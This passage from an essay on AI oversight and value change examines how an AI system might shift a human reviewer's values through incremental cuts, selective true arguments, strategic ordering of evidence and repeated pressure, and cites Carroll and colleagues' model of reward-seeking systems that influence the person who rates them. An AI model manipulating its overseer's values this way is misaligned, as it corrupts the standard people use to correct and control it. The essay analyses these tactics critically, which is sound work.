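A person can also find a better means to the same end. The reviewer might discover, for example, that deleting data after a month protects customers better than encrypting it. But people can disagree about what the end was. If she cares about privacy only because leaks hurt people, and she learns that a certain kind of leak hurts nobody, she can give privacy less weight without giving up anything she valued. If she cares about privacy for its own sake, she loses something she valued by making the same change. She may not know which is true of her. Someone could also describe her value so broadly ("doing right by customers") that any new weight looks like a new means to it.

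Changes that make a vague value more precise are harder to check. Suppose the reviewer has never considered whether a shop invades a customer's privacy by guessing from her purchases that she is pregnant. If the reviewer decides that it does, her idea of privacy becomes more precise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and if so, such gaps are normal. The reviewer's original value may have fitted the opposite answer equally well, so somebody could steer her towards one answer without contradicting anything she believed. Callard's aspiring wine student also fills in a value she only partly grasps, and she may end up far from her first idea of it.

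Other changes settle a conflict. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. To be consistent, he has to give up at least one of these opinions, but giving up any one of them would work. He may have to give away much of his money if he gives up the second, but not if he gives up the third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, however, that people can hold values they can't measure on a single scale. If so, a person who remains torn has not necessarily failed to think hard enough.

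The reviewer's eight-week programme is an example of reweighting. Afterwards she has the same two values and knows the same facts, but she decides many cases differently. It seems better to treat reweighting as a partial replacement of her values than as preserving them, and as a more serious one the more decisions it reverses. She would still have both values if the weight on privacy fell to 0.01, but she would then pass a plan marked 0 for privacy and 6 for usefulness, with a score of 5.94.

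If her values were fully replaced, she would judge plans by something else, such as how much money they make for her company. Even then she might describe the change as growth, as religious converts do when they say they have found what they were always looking for. They may be right, but they say this after converting, when their new beliefs may shape how they see their past.

These kinds of change differ in how much of the old standard is left to test the new one. If the reviewer corrects a privacy mark, she can use her old weights to confirm that the correction matters, but if she changes the weights themselves, she can only judge the result a mistake by the old ones. Real changes are usually mixed. An afternoon with angry customers might inform her, sharpen her idea of privacy and lower the weight she gives it. Philosophers have proposed more general tests that might sort out such cases.

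### What a person wants to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a second-order *volition* if the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. An addict who hates his craving has a second-order volition against it, and when he takes the drug anyway, he doesn't have the will he wants. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

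This suggests that a change preserves a person's values if it brings their desires closer to what they want to want. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove the craving for cigarettes loses a desire and gets the will they wanted. Suppose the reviewer thinks she is too rigid and wishes her weight on privacy were 0.5. A programme that changed the weight to 0.5 would pass this test, but one that changed it to 0.3 would not.

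The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. If a third-order desire has to endorse it, that desire needs endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. He later said that it is enough to be satisfied with the desire, meaning to have no wish to change. That stops the regress, but people can be satisfied because they are exhausted or see no alternative. To know whether the reviewer's satisfaction shows that a desire is her own, her manager would need to know how she came to be satisfied, which the hierarchy was supposed to make unnecessary.

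Higher-order desires are also not always more important than first-order ones. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If the reviewer mildly wishes she were more easygoing but is appalled by every leak she reads about, her reaction to the leaks may be better evidence of her values than her wish to be easygoing.

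Higher-order attitudes can also change, as Pettigrew noted, and a system might change them on purpose. It could spend three months persuading the reviewer that she is rigid and then offer a programme to cure her rigidity. Frankfurt's test is therefore much more useful if it relies on what she wanted before the system began influencing her.

Franklin and colleagues add *preference-change preferences*, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. The reviewer may be willing to let customers' experiences change how much weight she gives privacy, but not to let the system change it by choosing which plans she sees. She can hold this preference without knowing how much she will end up valuing privacy, so it applies to the year of open-ended conversations, whose outcome she can't endorse in advance. But she can't use it to judge whether a change preserves her values. She could freely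 choose a book, read it in conditions she approved of, and finish it indifferent to privacy. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change addresses the separate question of which ways of changing values are acceptable.

### What a fully informed person would want

People often defend a change by saying that someone who knew everything relevant would want it. The philosopher Peter Railton based his account of a person's good on this idea. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes the account this way: something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. The informed self acts as an adviser, much as someone who knows a whole city has no use for a map but would want a lost visitor to have one. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher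 Connie Rosati, explains that the adviser must grasp the person's possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually.

Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), depends on what a person's fully rational self would want her to do. This self has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If they did, every fully rational adviser would advise the reviewer to give privacy the same weight, whatever weight she started with.

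Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out something similar for humanity. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further alongside other people. It is *coherent* where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

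Yudkowsky calls the distance between the actual person and the extrapolation short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. Telling the reviewer a plan's true privacy mark involves only a short distance. If the system claims a wiser reviewer would set her weight at 0.3, she can ask it to explain why, but if she would agree only after completing the programme, she cannot check the claim beforehand.

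Yudkowsky thinks that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the disagreement is final. Yudkowsky's reasons for this rule are that people predict poorly and tend to meddle, and he says that AI requires different precautions. But the rule seems equally suitable for a system that stands to gain from its overseer's new values.

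He also suggests that distant future selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. Later in the essay, he decides that the AI's starting design should not necessarily include this rule. It would still be a sensible rule for the reviewer. She has a reason to stop if she expects her wiser self to reject the programme, but expecting her wiser self to welcome it isn't enough to go ahead.

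David Sobel doubts that there could be such an adviser. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argues that nobody could know from the inside what all of a person's possible lives would be like. Some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. For example, a woman might grow up in a closed religious community and never think of leaving. An adviser who remembered a thousand other lives couldn't experience hers as she does. The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say how anyone would react to that or why the reaction should be authoritative.

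Rosati objects that even if the adviser existed, the person might have no reason to listen. According to Norlin, she argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Absorbing every perspective would change the reviewer's character, and she could reasonably ask why the resulting stranger should guide her. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* discusses another form of the objection, that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so neglect her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by counting those ideals among the motivations. This lets the reviewer's wish to be less rigid count, but it doesn't determine how much it should weigh against her dislike of leaks.

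Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns, but can't explain the appeal to Carlsmith as he is now. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or may have gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell which.

One response is to limit what the adviser can recommend. Shemmer argues that the adviser can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, or one that she couldn't acquire rationally. The adviser's recommendations therefore depend on what it could reliably convey to her. Under a similar rule, the system could defend a weight of 0.3 by appealing to a wiser reviewer only if it could give the actual reviewer reasons that she could follow while her weight was still 0.7. This would exclude a programme that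 worked by habit or repetition, even if it led to a better weight.

Information also may not settle what to value. Carlsmith points out that if the facts a person has now don't determine what to want for its own sake, it is unclear why having all the facts would. Learning can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in reasoning but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would say it had helped them see more clearly. Anyone who appeals to a person's fully informed self therefore has to decide whether that self has read the novel.

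Deciding which conditions are ideal also involves values. Philosophers usually imagine the adviser as calm and unhurried, but Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. The reviewer may choose badly if her actual preferences determine the conditions, but if her idealised preferences determine them, almost any process could qualify, just as thorough brainwashing passes the test for nudges.

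The convergence Smith expects would avoid some of this, but it would also need explaining. In a discussion of extrapolated volition under his post *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong suggests counting a process's end points. If people with very different values all end up in a few places, the process may be determining the result more than their original values are. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could reply that everyone has found them, and the pattern alone wouldn't show who was right.

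Full information is still a good test for the changes at the start of the list. If the reviewer would drop an objection as soon as she saw the encryption, dropping it fits what she already values. Before the test can be applied to changes to her weights, someone has to decide which version of her is the adviser.

### Reflection and the order of considerations

John Rawls described a method, *reflective equilibrium*, that doesn't require an all-knowing adviser. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revises whichever they are less sure of until the two fit. If the reviewer's rule makes her refuse a hospital app that would have helped many patients, she might give privacy less weight, make an exception for hospitals, or decide that the refusal was right after all. She would at least have checked any change she made this way against her other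 beliefs.

But the result may depend on the order in which she meets the considerations. Suppose she hears one account from a customer ruined by a leak, which suggests a weight on privacy of 0.9, and another from a customer who went without a service she had blocked, which suggests 0.3. After each account, she moves her weight halfway to the suggested one. If she hears about the leak first, her weight goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and then to 0.55. If she hears about the blocked service first, it goes from 0.7 to 0.5 and then back to 0.7. The plan she originally refused scores 5.15 and passes in the first case, but scores 4.1 and fails in the second.

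Going back and forth between the same accounts doesn't help, because she would end up swinging between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which she considered last. If she could hold both in mind and move towards their average, she would settle at 0.6, where the plan scores 4.8 and fails. Real reflection is less mechanical, and a thoughtful person would notice that she was alternating. The example still shows how a system could affect her conclusion using only true accounts, by choosing which one she heard last.

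Ordinary lives have the same feature on a larger scale. Carlsmith describes someone who happens to meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. Because of her, he moves to Delaware, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have become equally thoughtful and coherent but with quite different values. So the coherence of a person's values doesn't show that they are the values she started with. The reviewer could get better evidence by asking other people to present the considerations to her in several different orders. If she reached roughly the same weight each time, the system's choice of order probably had little effect on the result.

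### The murder pill

A person can approve of a change in advance even though it replaces one of their values. erratio, a member of the online forum LessWrong, describes a "murder pill" that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do what he now finds abhorrent. erratio asks whether anything could persuade him to take it, and whether it would be ethical to force it on him so that he could defend himself against a serial killer. Gandhi might agree to take the pill if he learned that many people would die unless he killed someone, because his concern for life would then give him a reason to stop being a pacifist. A person who would refuse a large change may also accept it in small pieces.

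Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* divides the pill into small doses. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to become a murderer, but he accepts a million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills, because he is sure that he would still pursue his pacifist ideals at 95% of his present reluctance. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks that 90% would be fine. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, the pills will eventually produce one who kills indiscriminately.

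Alexander suggests that Gandhi could set a limit of five pills, rather than refuse the first, and give himself a strong reason to keep to it. For example, he could give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit has to hold even if he later changes his mind, since the 95% Gandhi would like to set a new one at 90%.

The same problem can arise even when no money is offered. Suppose the reviewer would accept any single cut of 0.1 in the weight she gives privacy but would refuse a cut of 0.4. The system proposes four cuts of 0.1, one at a time.

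| Cuts accepted | Weight on privacy | Distance from her first weight | Score of the plan she refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.1, fails |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.8, fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.5, passes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.2, passes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.9, passes |

She never accepts a cut larger than 0.1, and her attitude to large cuts never changes. She reaches 0.3 because she measures each proposal from her current position. If she measured every proposal from 0.7 and allowed a total change of only 0.1, she would refuse the second cut, and the plan would still fail.

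Even the first cut to the privacy weight can do harm. A plan marked 3 for privacy and 9 for usefulness scores 4.8 when the privacy weight is 0.7 and 5.4 when it is 0.6, so it passes after a single step. Whether a step is small depends on which plans are near the pass mark, and the customers those plans affect may not consider it small.

### Do approved steps add up to an approved whole?

Sometimes a series of acceptable steps does add up to an acceptable whole. If the reviewer corrects a hundred privacy marks and each correction is right, the hundred together are right as well, because the standard she uses to check them stays the same. Each step of a valid proof likewise preserves truth completely, so someone who accepts every step has no good reason to reject the conclusion merely because it is surprising. But each cut to her weight preserves her values only approximately, and the differences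 accumulate.

It can be hard to tell which kind of series one is in. In his post, Armstrong imagines wanting to be more altruistic and passing through a series of improved versions of himself. He comes to care equally about all sentient creatures, and then about living things in general. By the seventh version, he also values objects and dislikes their destruction. Each step can look like a better understanding of altruism, yet the original Armstrong presumably never wanted to protect rocks. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines showing the series to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it.

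Readers disagreed about the answer. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to keep anyone's values intact. Another chose the last, because it is plainly wrong and the earlier steps had reasons behind them. They also disagreed about whether the first Armstrong should have to approve the later ones. One reader thought he must approve at least the second version before the process goes further. Another thought he should have no say in the final result until he has gone through all the arguments, since his own values may have implications he hasn't noticed. That is a good argument if every step is an inference he could follow, but it doesn't apply to the reviewer's four cuts, because no argument leads from 0.7 to 0.6 and she is only willing to tolerate the difference.

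A third reader proposed that an AI should forecast all the later changes that a first change would lead to, and make the first only if the person, judging by their present values, would accept the whole series. This would stop the four cuts, since she would refuse 0.3. But the same reader noted that a committed racist would then never become less racist. Another reader suggested that children might also veto growing up if they foresaw that they would care more about work and less about play. So the earlier self's refusal can't show that a change would be bad.

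The reviewer agreed to four separate cuts, the first from 0.7 to 0.6 and the last from 0.4 to 0.3. She never agreed to move from 0.7 to 0.3, and she would have refused if anyone had asked her at the start. Her last approval doesn't cover the whole change, because by then she had already moved most of the way. If she had known about all four cuts and accepted them together, each approval would have been a stage of a plan she had endorsed. Many people who change gradually may have endorsed such a plan, but she had not.

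It also matters whether anyone planned the series. If her weight drifts over ten years of ordinary work, there may never have been an overall change that anyone could have asked her to approve. But a system that intends or predicts four cuts can tell her at the first request that it expects her to end up at 0.3. If it asks only about 0.6, it is splitting up a proposal that it has reason to think she would reject.

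## Does the way a value change comes about make it legitimate?

If a system moves the reviewer's weight from 0.7 to 0.3 through four separate requests, knowing that she would refuse the whole change, it treats her badly even if 0.3 turns out to be the better weight. Nora Ammann builds a general account on judgements like this. Her essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that developers must make sure AI systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, whatever values result. Elster objected to sour grapes on similar grounds.

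Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by the process that produced it, because a change in values also changes the standard for judging the result. But an overseer can recognise, under either her old or her new values, that someone hid from her where the change was leading. Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. For example, a voter may dislike a government's policies and still accept that it won a fair election.

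### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert he attends with a jazz-loving friend, but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, struggles at first, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video recommender system supplies a stream of videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

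All three people end up loving jazz, which is harmless, so the result can't explain why Elsa's story is disturbing and Daniel's isn't. Ammann suggests that the cases differ in self-determination, or how far the person directs the process, and in whether the person can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel had a reason of his own to begin, which Callard would call proleptic, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology until she could no longer direct the change. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, the company's profits helped determine which videos appeared, and compulsive viewing makes it harder to step back.

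The reviewer's year of open-ended conversations could resemble Daniel's listening if she chose the topics and could bring in other people. The eight-week programme is more like Finley's case, because she agreed to it but the system chose the outcome. Since the programme also gradually weakens her reason to stop, the ability to correct course has to mean more than being free to leave.

Ammann presents the account as a starting point, says that self-determination doesn't settle every case, and wants to test her view against parenting and education. Readers of the essays soon found other hard cases. One reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change now, and again with more knowledge, even though they couldn't turn back in the middle. A single dose of psilocybin is one example. The reader concluded that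 a change can be acceptable without being legitimate.

Ammann sees the appeal of this, but doubts that anyone could know what a person's wiser self would accept, or that there is only one such self. She grants that her criteria would sometimes block good changes. For example, they would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war. She thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes, and this seems right, since other people will want buttons for other values.

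Another reader tried simpler rules for which value changes are legitimate and found an exception to each. A rule against physical interference with the brain would rule out an iron bar through the skull, but it would also rule out antidepressants, which help people. Taking a drug voluntarily isn't enough if the person doesn't know what it will do to them, and Gandhi's pills show that knowing isn't enough either. The same reader thought that people worry too much about value change, because everyone absorbs the values of the groups they join. That is true of ordinary friendships, but friends influence each other in both directions, and one friend rarely plans which values another will end up with.

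A third reader argued that a person's real values are those they never want to change, and that everything else is a means to them. On this view, Daniel only found a new way to enjoy something he already valued. But the reader's list of fixed values includes some about how other values should change, so people would still have to work out which ways of changing are acceptable.

The same question applies to the values people already hold. Leaders have stirred up nationalism for their own ends, and employers may have taught people to crave professional success. Ammann agrees that influences like these shape everyone's judgments about legitimacy. If the reviewer's 0.7 came from her company's fear of lawsuits, she has a reason to reconsider it, but that doesn't entitle the system to choose a replacement.

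### Causing change and blocking it

Ammann's two risks are opposites. The risk of causing illegitimate change arises partly because a system that predicts what people want can become more accurate either by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. An AI assistant that orders a man's meals might narrow his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries, without anybody intending this. One critic replied that recommender systems don't always make people more predictable, since a sensational headline may get a click today and leave the user harder to predict next month. Ammann accepted that the pressure comes partly from the business around the system.

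She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse* to explain the risk of blocking legitimate change. When people express a value as a number, they pay attention to what the number measures and notice less of what it leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades may neglect curiosity and wisdom and not notice the loss. AI could make this worse. A manager who reads job applications sometimes learns from an unusual one what the firm should have been looking for, but a system that sorts applications by fixed criteria will discard the unusual one more reliably than any manager would.

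The reviewer's own rule can have the same problem. Suppose the system stored her weights and showed her only the plans that passed under them. It would never change her values, but she might never see the hospital app that would have persuaded her to make an exception for hospitals. So freezing an overseer's values is not a neutral safeguard. Ammann compares it to a society that keeps its members from any pursuit that might change them. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so need room to change their minds.

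### Tests that look at a value's history

Philosophers had already asked a similar question about whether a desire is a person's own. Frankfurt's answer depended on what people want to want, but a skilled manipulator can alter that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), some theories of autonomy therefore look at how the person came to be the way they are.

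Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions that the philosopher John Christman had proposed two years earlier. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

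In later work Christman asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* gives the example of someone who wants cheesecake because a hypnotist planted the desire. If learning about the hypnotist makes the person feel alienated from the desire, it isn't autonomous by this test.

The usual counterexample to Christman's test is manipulation that teaches its victim to approve of being manipulated. Killmister describes Meredith, a young woman who decides to have breast implants after her much older partner says he would find her more attractive with them. If Meredith has fully absorbed certain norms of beauty, she may also approve of the upbringing that taught them to her, and she will then pass the test. Killmister partly defends Christman. A woman who has absorbed only some of these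 norms can compare them with her other beliefs, and if she still accepts them, they may have become hers. If indoctrination shaped all her values, denying that they are hers seems to assume that she had a true self before society influenced her. Killmister still thinks the test needs further conditions.

Judging a value by whether the person would have resisted the way it developed can also rule out values that are their own. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits that he might love playing the piano and hate the way his teacher taught him. He would have resisted the lessons, but the love of playing is surely his own.

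The reviewer's answer may depend on when someone asks her. If the system spent three months persuading her that she is too rigid, she might object on discovering this in the first week but be grateful for it in the twelfth. Christman's original wording favours asking early, because it concerns whether a person resists a desire while it is developing.

In his own account, Mele focuses on what the process does to a person's abilities. In an example that Killmister retells, Ann devotes her life to philosophy, while her colleague Beth prefers a more rounded life. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has someone secretly alter her brain to give her Ann's values. The two women now have the same psychology, so only their histories can explain why the values are Ann's own and not Beth's.

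According to Mele, a person is *compelled* to hold a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and she is now practically unable to shed it. He makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, and another if she has other values that support the new one and nobody compelled her to hold those.

Mele's test makes an exception for bypassing that the person arranged, and that exception is hard to apply here. Suppose the eight-week programme works by conditioning, which needs no reasoning from the reviewer, and she knows this when she signs up. Odysseus arranged for his crew to tie him to the mast, but the reviewer has only accepted an offer. If accepting counts as arranging, the programme passes the test because she consented to it, so we can't use the test to judge whether her consent was good enough.

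### Upbringing

Killmister's main objection to Mele concerns young children, who can't yet reflect on what they learn, so nearly everything their parents teach them bypasses reflection. Mele gives the example of parents who describe hell so vividly that their child can never question the family's religion. Killmister agrees that this undermines autonomy, but points out that children learn to love their parents, care about other people's needs and respect evidence in much the same way, and adults can't easily shed those attitudes either. An adult may endorse them on reflection, but that reflection relies on a respect for evidence that somebody instilled. Ammann's first criterion faces the same objection, because young children don't direct their own education.

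It seems more promising to judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do. A child who learns to respect evidence can use it to question everything else, including the teacher, whereas a child taught to be terrified of hell is too frightened to question that belief. Ammann's second criterion can accommodate this test if it allows people to correct course years later.

In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) argues that adults need a similar ability for their values to remain their own. He begins with Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin to study it. She later discovers that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought, but she can't stop. She acquired her desire for heroin autonomously, but she no longer controls it. Yet being unable to give up a value isn't always a defect. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could "do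 no other", and his convictions seem entirely his own. Weimer distinguishes the two cases by how each person would respond to important new evidence. If Luther had learned that a translator had forged the passages he relied on, he should have been able to see that this mattered and revise his views.

The reviewer could take a comparable test after her programme, in which someone shows her that a plan she approved at 0.3 had helped stalkers find customers' homes. If she can see that this bears on her weights, and could raise the weight on privacy if she thought it necessary, she has kept an important ability. But that wouldn't make the programme legitimate, because Beth might pass the same test after the dean's interference.

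The childhood problem can also arise in adults. A new reviewer who has never thought about data protection might learn her job entirely from the system she will oversee. The system wouldn't replace her weights, because she has none yet, and a well-taught course wouldn't bypass her reasoning. But the system would still have supplied the standard she uses to judge it. Looking only at what happens in her mind would miss the problem, which is that the system is the wrong party to teach her.

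### What counts as manipulation?

Many medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, they agree much less about what manipulation is. Most writers distinguish it from coercion and rational persuasion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% death rate, so that patients are more likely to choose it, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people notice.

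The philosopher Robert Noggle instead treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. A guilt trip counts as manipulation if the person attempting it knows that the guilt is out of proportion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account, but calls it the most influential one and says that it avoids the counterexamples to defining manipulation as hidden influence.

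The two accounts can give different answers about an AI system. Suppose a system has found that reviewers approve more plans if they hear last from the customer who went without a service, so it always puts that customer last. If it doesn't tell the reviewers, this is hidden influence. Whether it is also trickery depends on whether the system has any view about how much the customer's story should move them, and a system trained only to win approval may have none. Hidden influence is also easier for a manager to investigate, because she can find out what the system disclosed more easily than what it believed. But a manager who looks only for hidden influence will miss a system that openly offers the programme every morning until the reviewer gives in.

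The fact that the system has to present the accounts in some order doesn't necessarily excuse the order it chooses. The Stanford entry answers a similar defence with the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train. He still has no excuse if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

### Argument from a far more capable persuader

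A persuader can mislead people with true statements and sound reasoning by leaving things out, even though rational argument is supposed to be the respectful alternative to manipulation. Suppose 40 true considerations bear on the reviewer's weights, 20 favouring privacy and 20 favouring usefulness, and each one she reads moves her weight on privacy by 0.02 in the direction it favours. If the system shows her all 40, her weight doesn't change. If it shows her only the 20 for usefulness, her weight falls by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3. Seven of them are enough to lower it to 0.56, at which she approves the plan she once refused.

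Showing her both sides would correct this, but a brilliant persuader could still present one side better than the other. If it could have persuaded her to raise the weight to 0.9 just as easily, her new weight mainly reflects which side it chose to argue.

People often learn from teachers who are cleverer than they are, and a student can check each step of a proof that she could never have found. If the reviewer can check the system's case for 0.3 in the same way, the system's intelligence is no objection. But arguments about how much to care about something can seldom be checked like this. The reviewer has to judge them partly by how convincing they feel, and the system is an expert at making them feel convincing. She may therefore be unable to find a flaw, even though she is free to stop reading at any time.

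Ammann sees little reason to think that human psychology would hold up against a superintelligent persuader. Experiments are needed to show how far present chatbots shift people's values. In principle, rational argument can undermine a listener's self-direction when the persuader controls every means the listener has of testing it. The more capable the persuader is relative to the listener, the more the listener needs help from someone else.

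### What may outsiders do?

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, claims that someone can do wrong by arguing with a listener even if they are no cleverer than the listener. He asks when one person may try to stop another from making a transformative choice. In one of his cases, Charlie considers trying to stop his brother Adam from becoming a parent. Charlie can't justify this by saying Adam would be worse off, because even if Charlie has children himself, he doesn't know what parenthood would be like for Adam. And if becoming a parent would change Adam's interests, Charlie has no clear reason to favour Adam's present interests over his future ones.

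Akhlaghi proposes that people have a right to *revelatory autonomy*, the right to decide for themselves to make a transformative choice and so discover who they will become. He bases this right on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as it would if the choice were to go on a killing spree. Interfering with a decision to go to university needs a stronger justification than interfering with a decision to eat a first cheeseburger, because university is more likely to change a person's core values.

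Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. Charlie may respect Adam's ability to reason and still press an argument so early or so forcefully that Adam has no chance to think the matter through for himself. Charlie also wrongs Adam if he argues as though he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. According to a summary of the paper by Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi still allows people to give factual information to someone who asks for it, and urges more care with unrequested advice.

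Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject the right Akhlaghi proposes. They argue that it can't cover many transformative choices and would cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think it accounts for what people can't know in advance no better than the views Akhlaghi dismisses. This is a serious problem for Akhlaghi, because Charlie may be unable to tell whether parenthood would transform Adam. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald do keep what they regard as his main insight, that interfering with such choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than people suppose.

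Akhlaghi writes only about preventing transformations, whereas the system aims to bring one about. The right he defends is worded to protect a person who chooses to change, but his reason for it seems to apply equally to a person who chooses to stay the same, since she is also deciding who to be.

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right to affirm the person one has been by turning down a transformative choice. In one of Silver's examples, Samuel is seventeen and has enough credits to skip his last year of school. His parents would wrong him by making him start university early, even if he would be happier for it. In another example, adapted from the film *The Terminator*, a man from the future demands that Sarah Connor have the child who will save humanity. Perhaps she ought to have the child, but demanding it may still wrong her.

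Silver bases the right on the person having shaped her present values herself, so it doesn't depend on those values being good. Silver accepts that the right therefore gives less protection to people who have only just become autonomous. The new reviewer who learned all her standards from the system would also have little of her own to affirm.

Silver writes of compelling people to change, but means no more than what Akhlaghi calls interference, so the argument can also cover pressure and persuasion. Merely describing an option is not interference. If the reviewer asks how she could improve and the system tells her about the programme once, with its forecast, the decision is still hers. But the system interferes with her choice to stay as she is if it raises the subject unprompted every morning, or prepares its plans badly until she enrols.

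Silver allows that people can forfeit the right by wronging others, as a bully does. Patients who go without a service because the reviewer is strict might say she has forfeited it. But her company can overrule her or give the job to someone else, so it can protect the patients without changing what she values.

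## What does a system that seeks approval gain by changing the person who approves?

A system might offer the reviewer its programme whether or not a developer gave it that goal. If its training rewards high ratings, and a changed reviewer would give higher ones, then changing her is a way to score well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when it is the best way. In the paper's first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

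### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the system's available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays fixed, which suits a game of chess but not a person whose values may change.

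Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five components:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as which plans the reviewer's company is using.
- Θ is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, such as the reviewer with a weight of 0.7 on privacy and the reviewer with a weight of 0.3. The letter θ stands for any one of them.
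- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as proposing a plan or running the programme.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′, if the world was in state *s* and the person in cognitive state θ.
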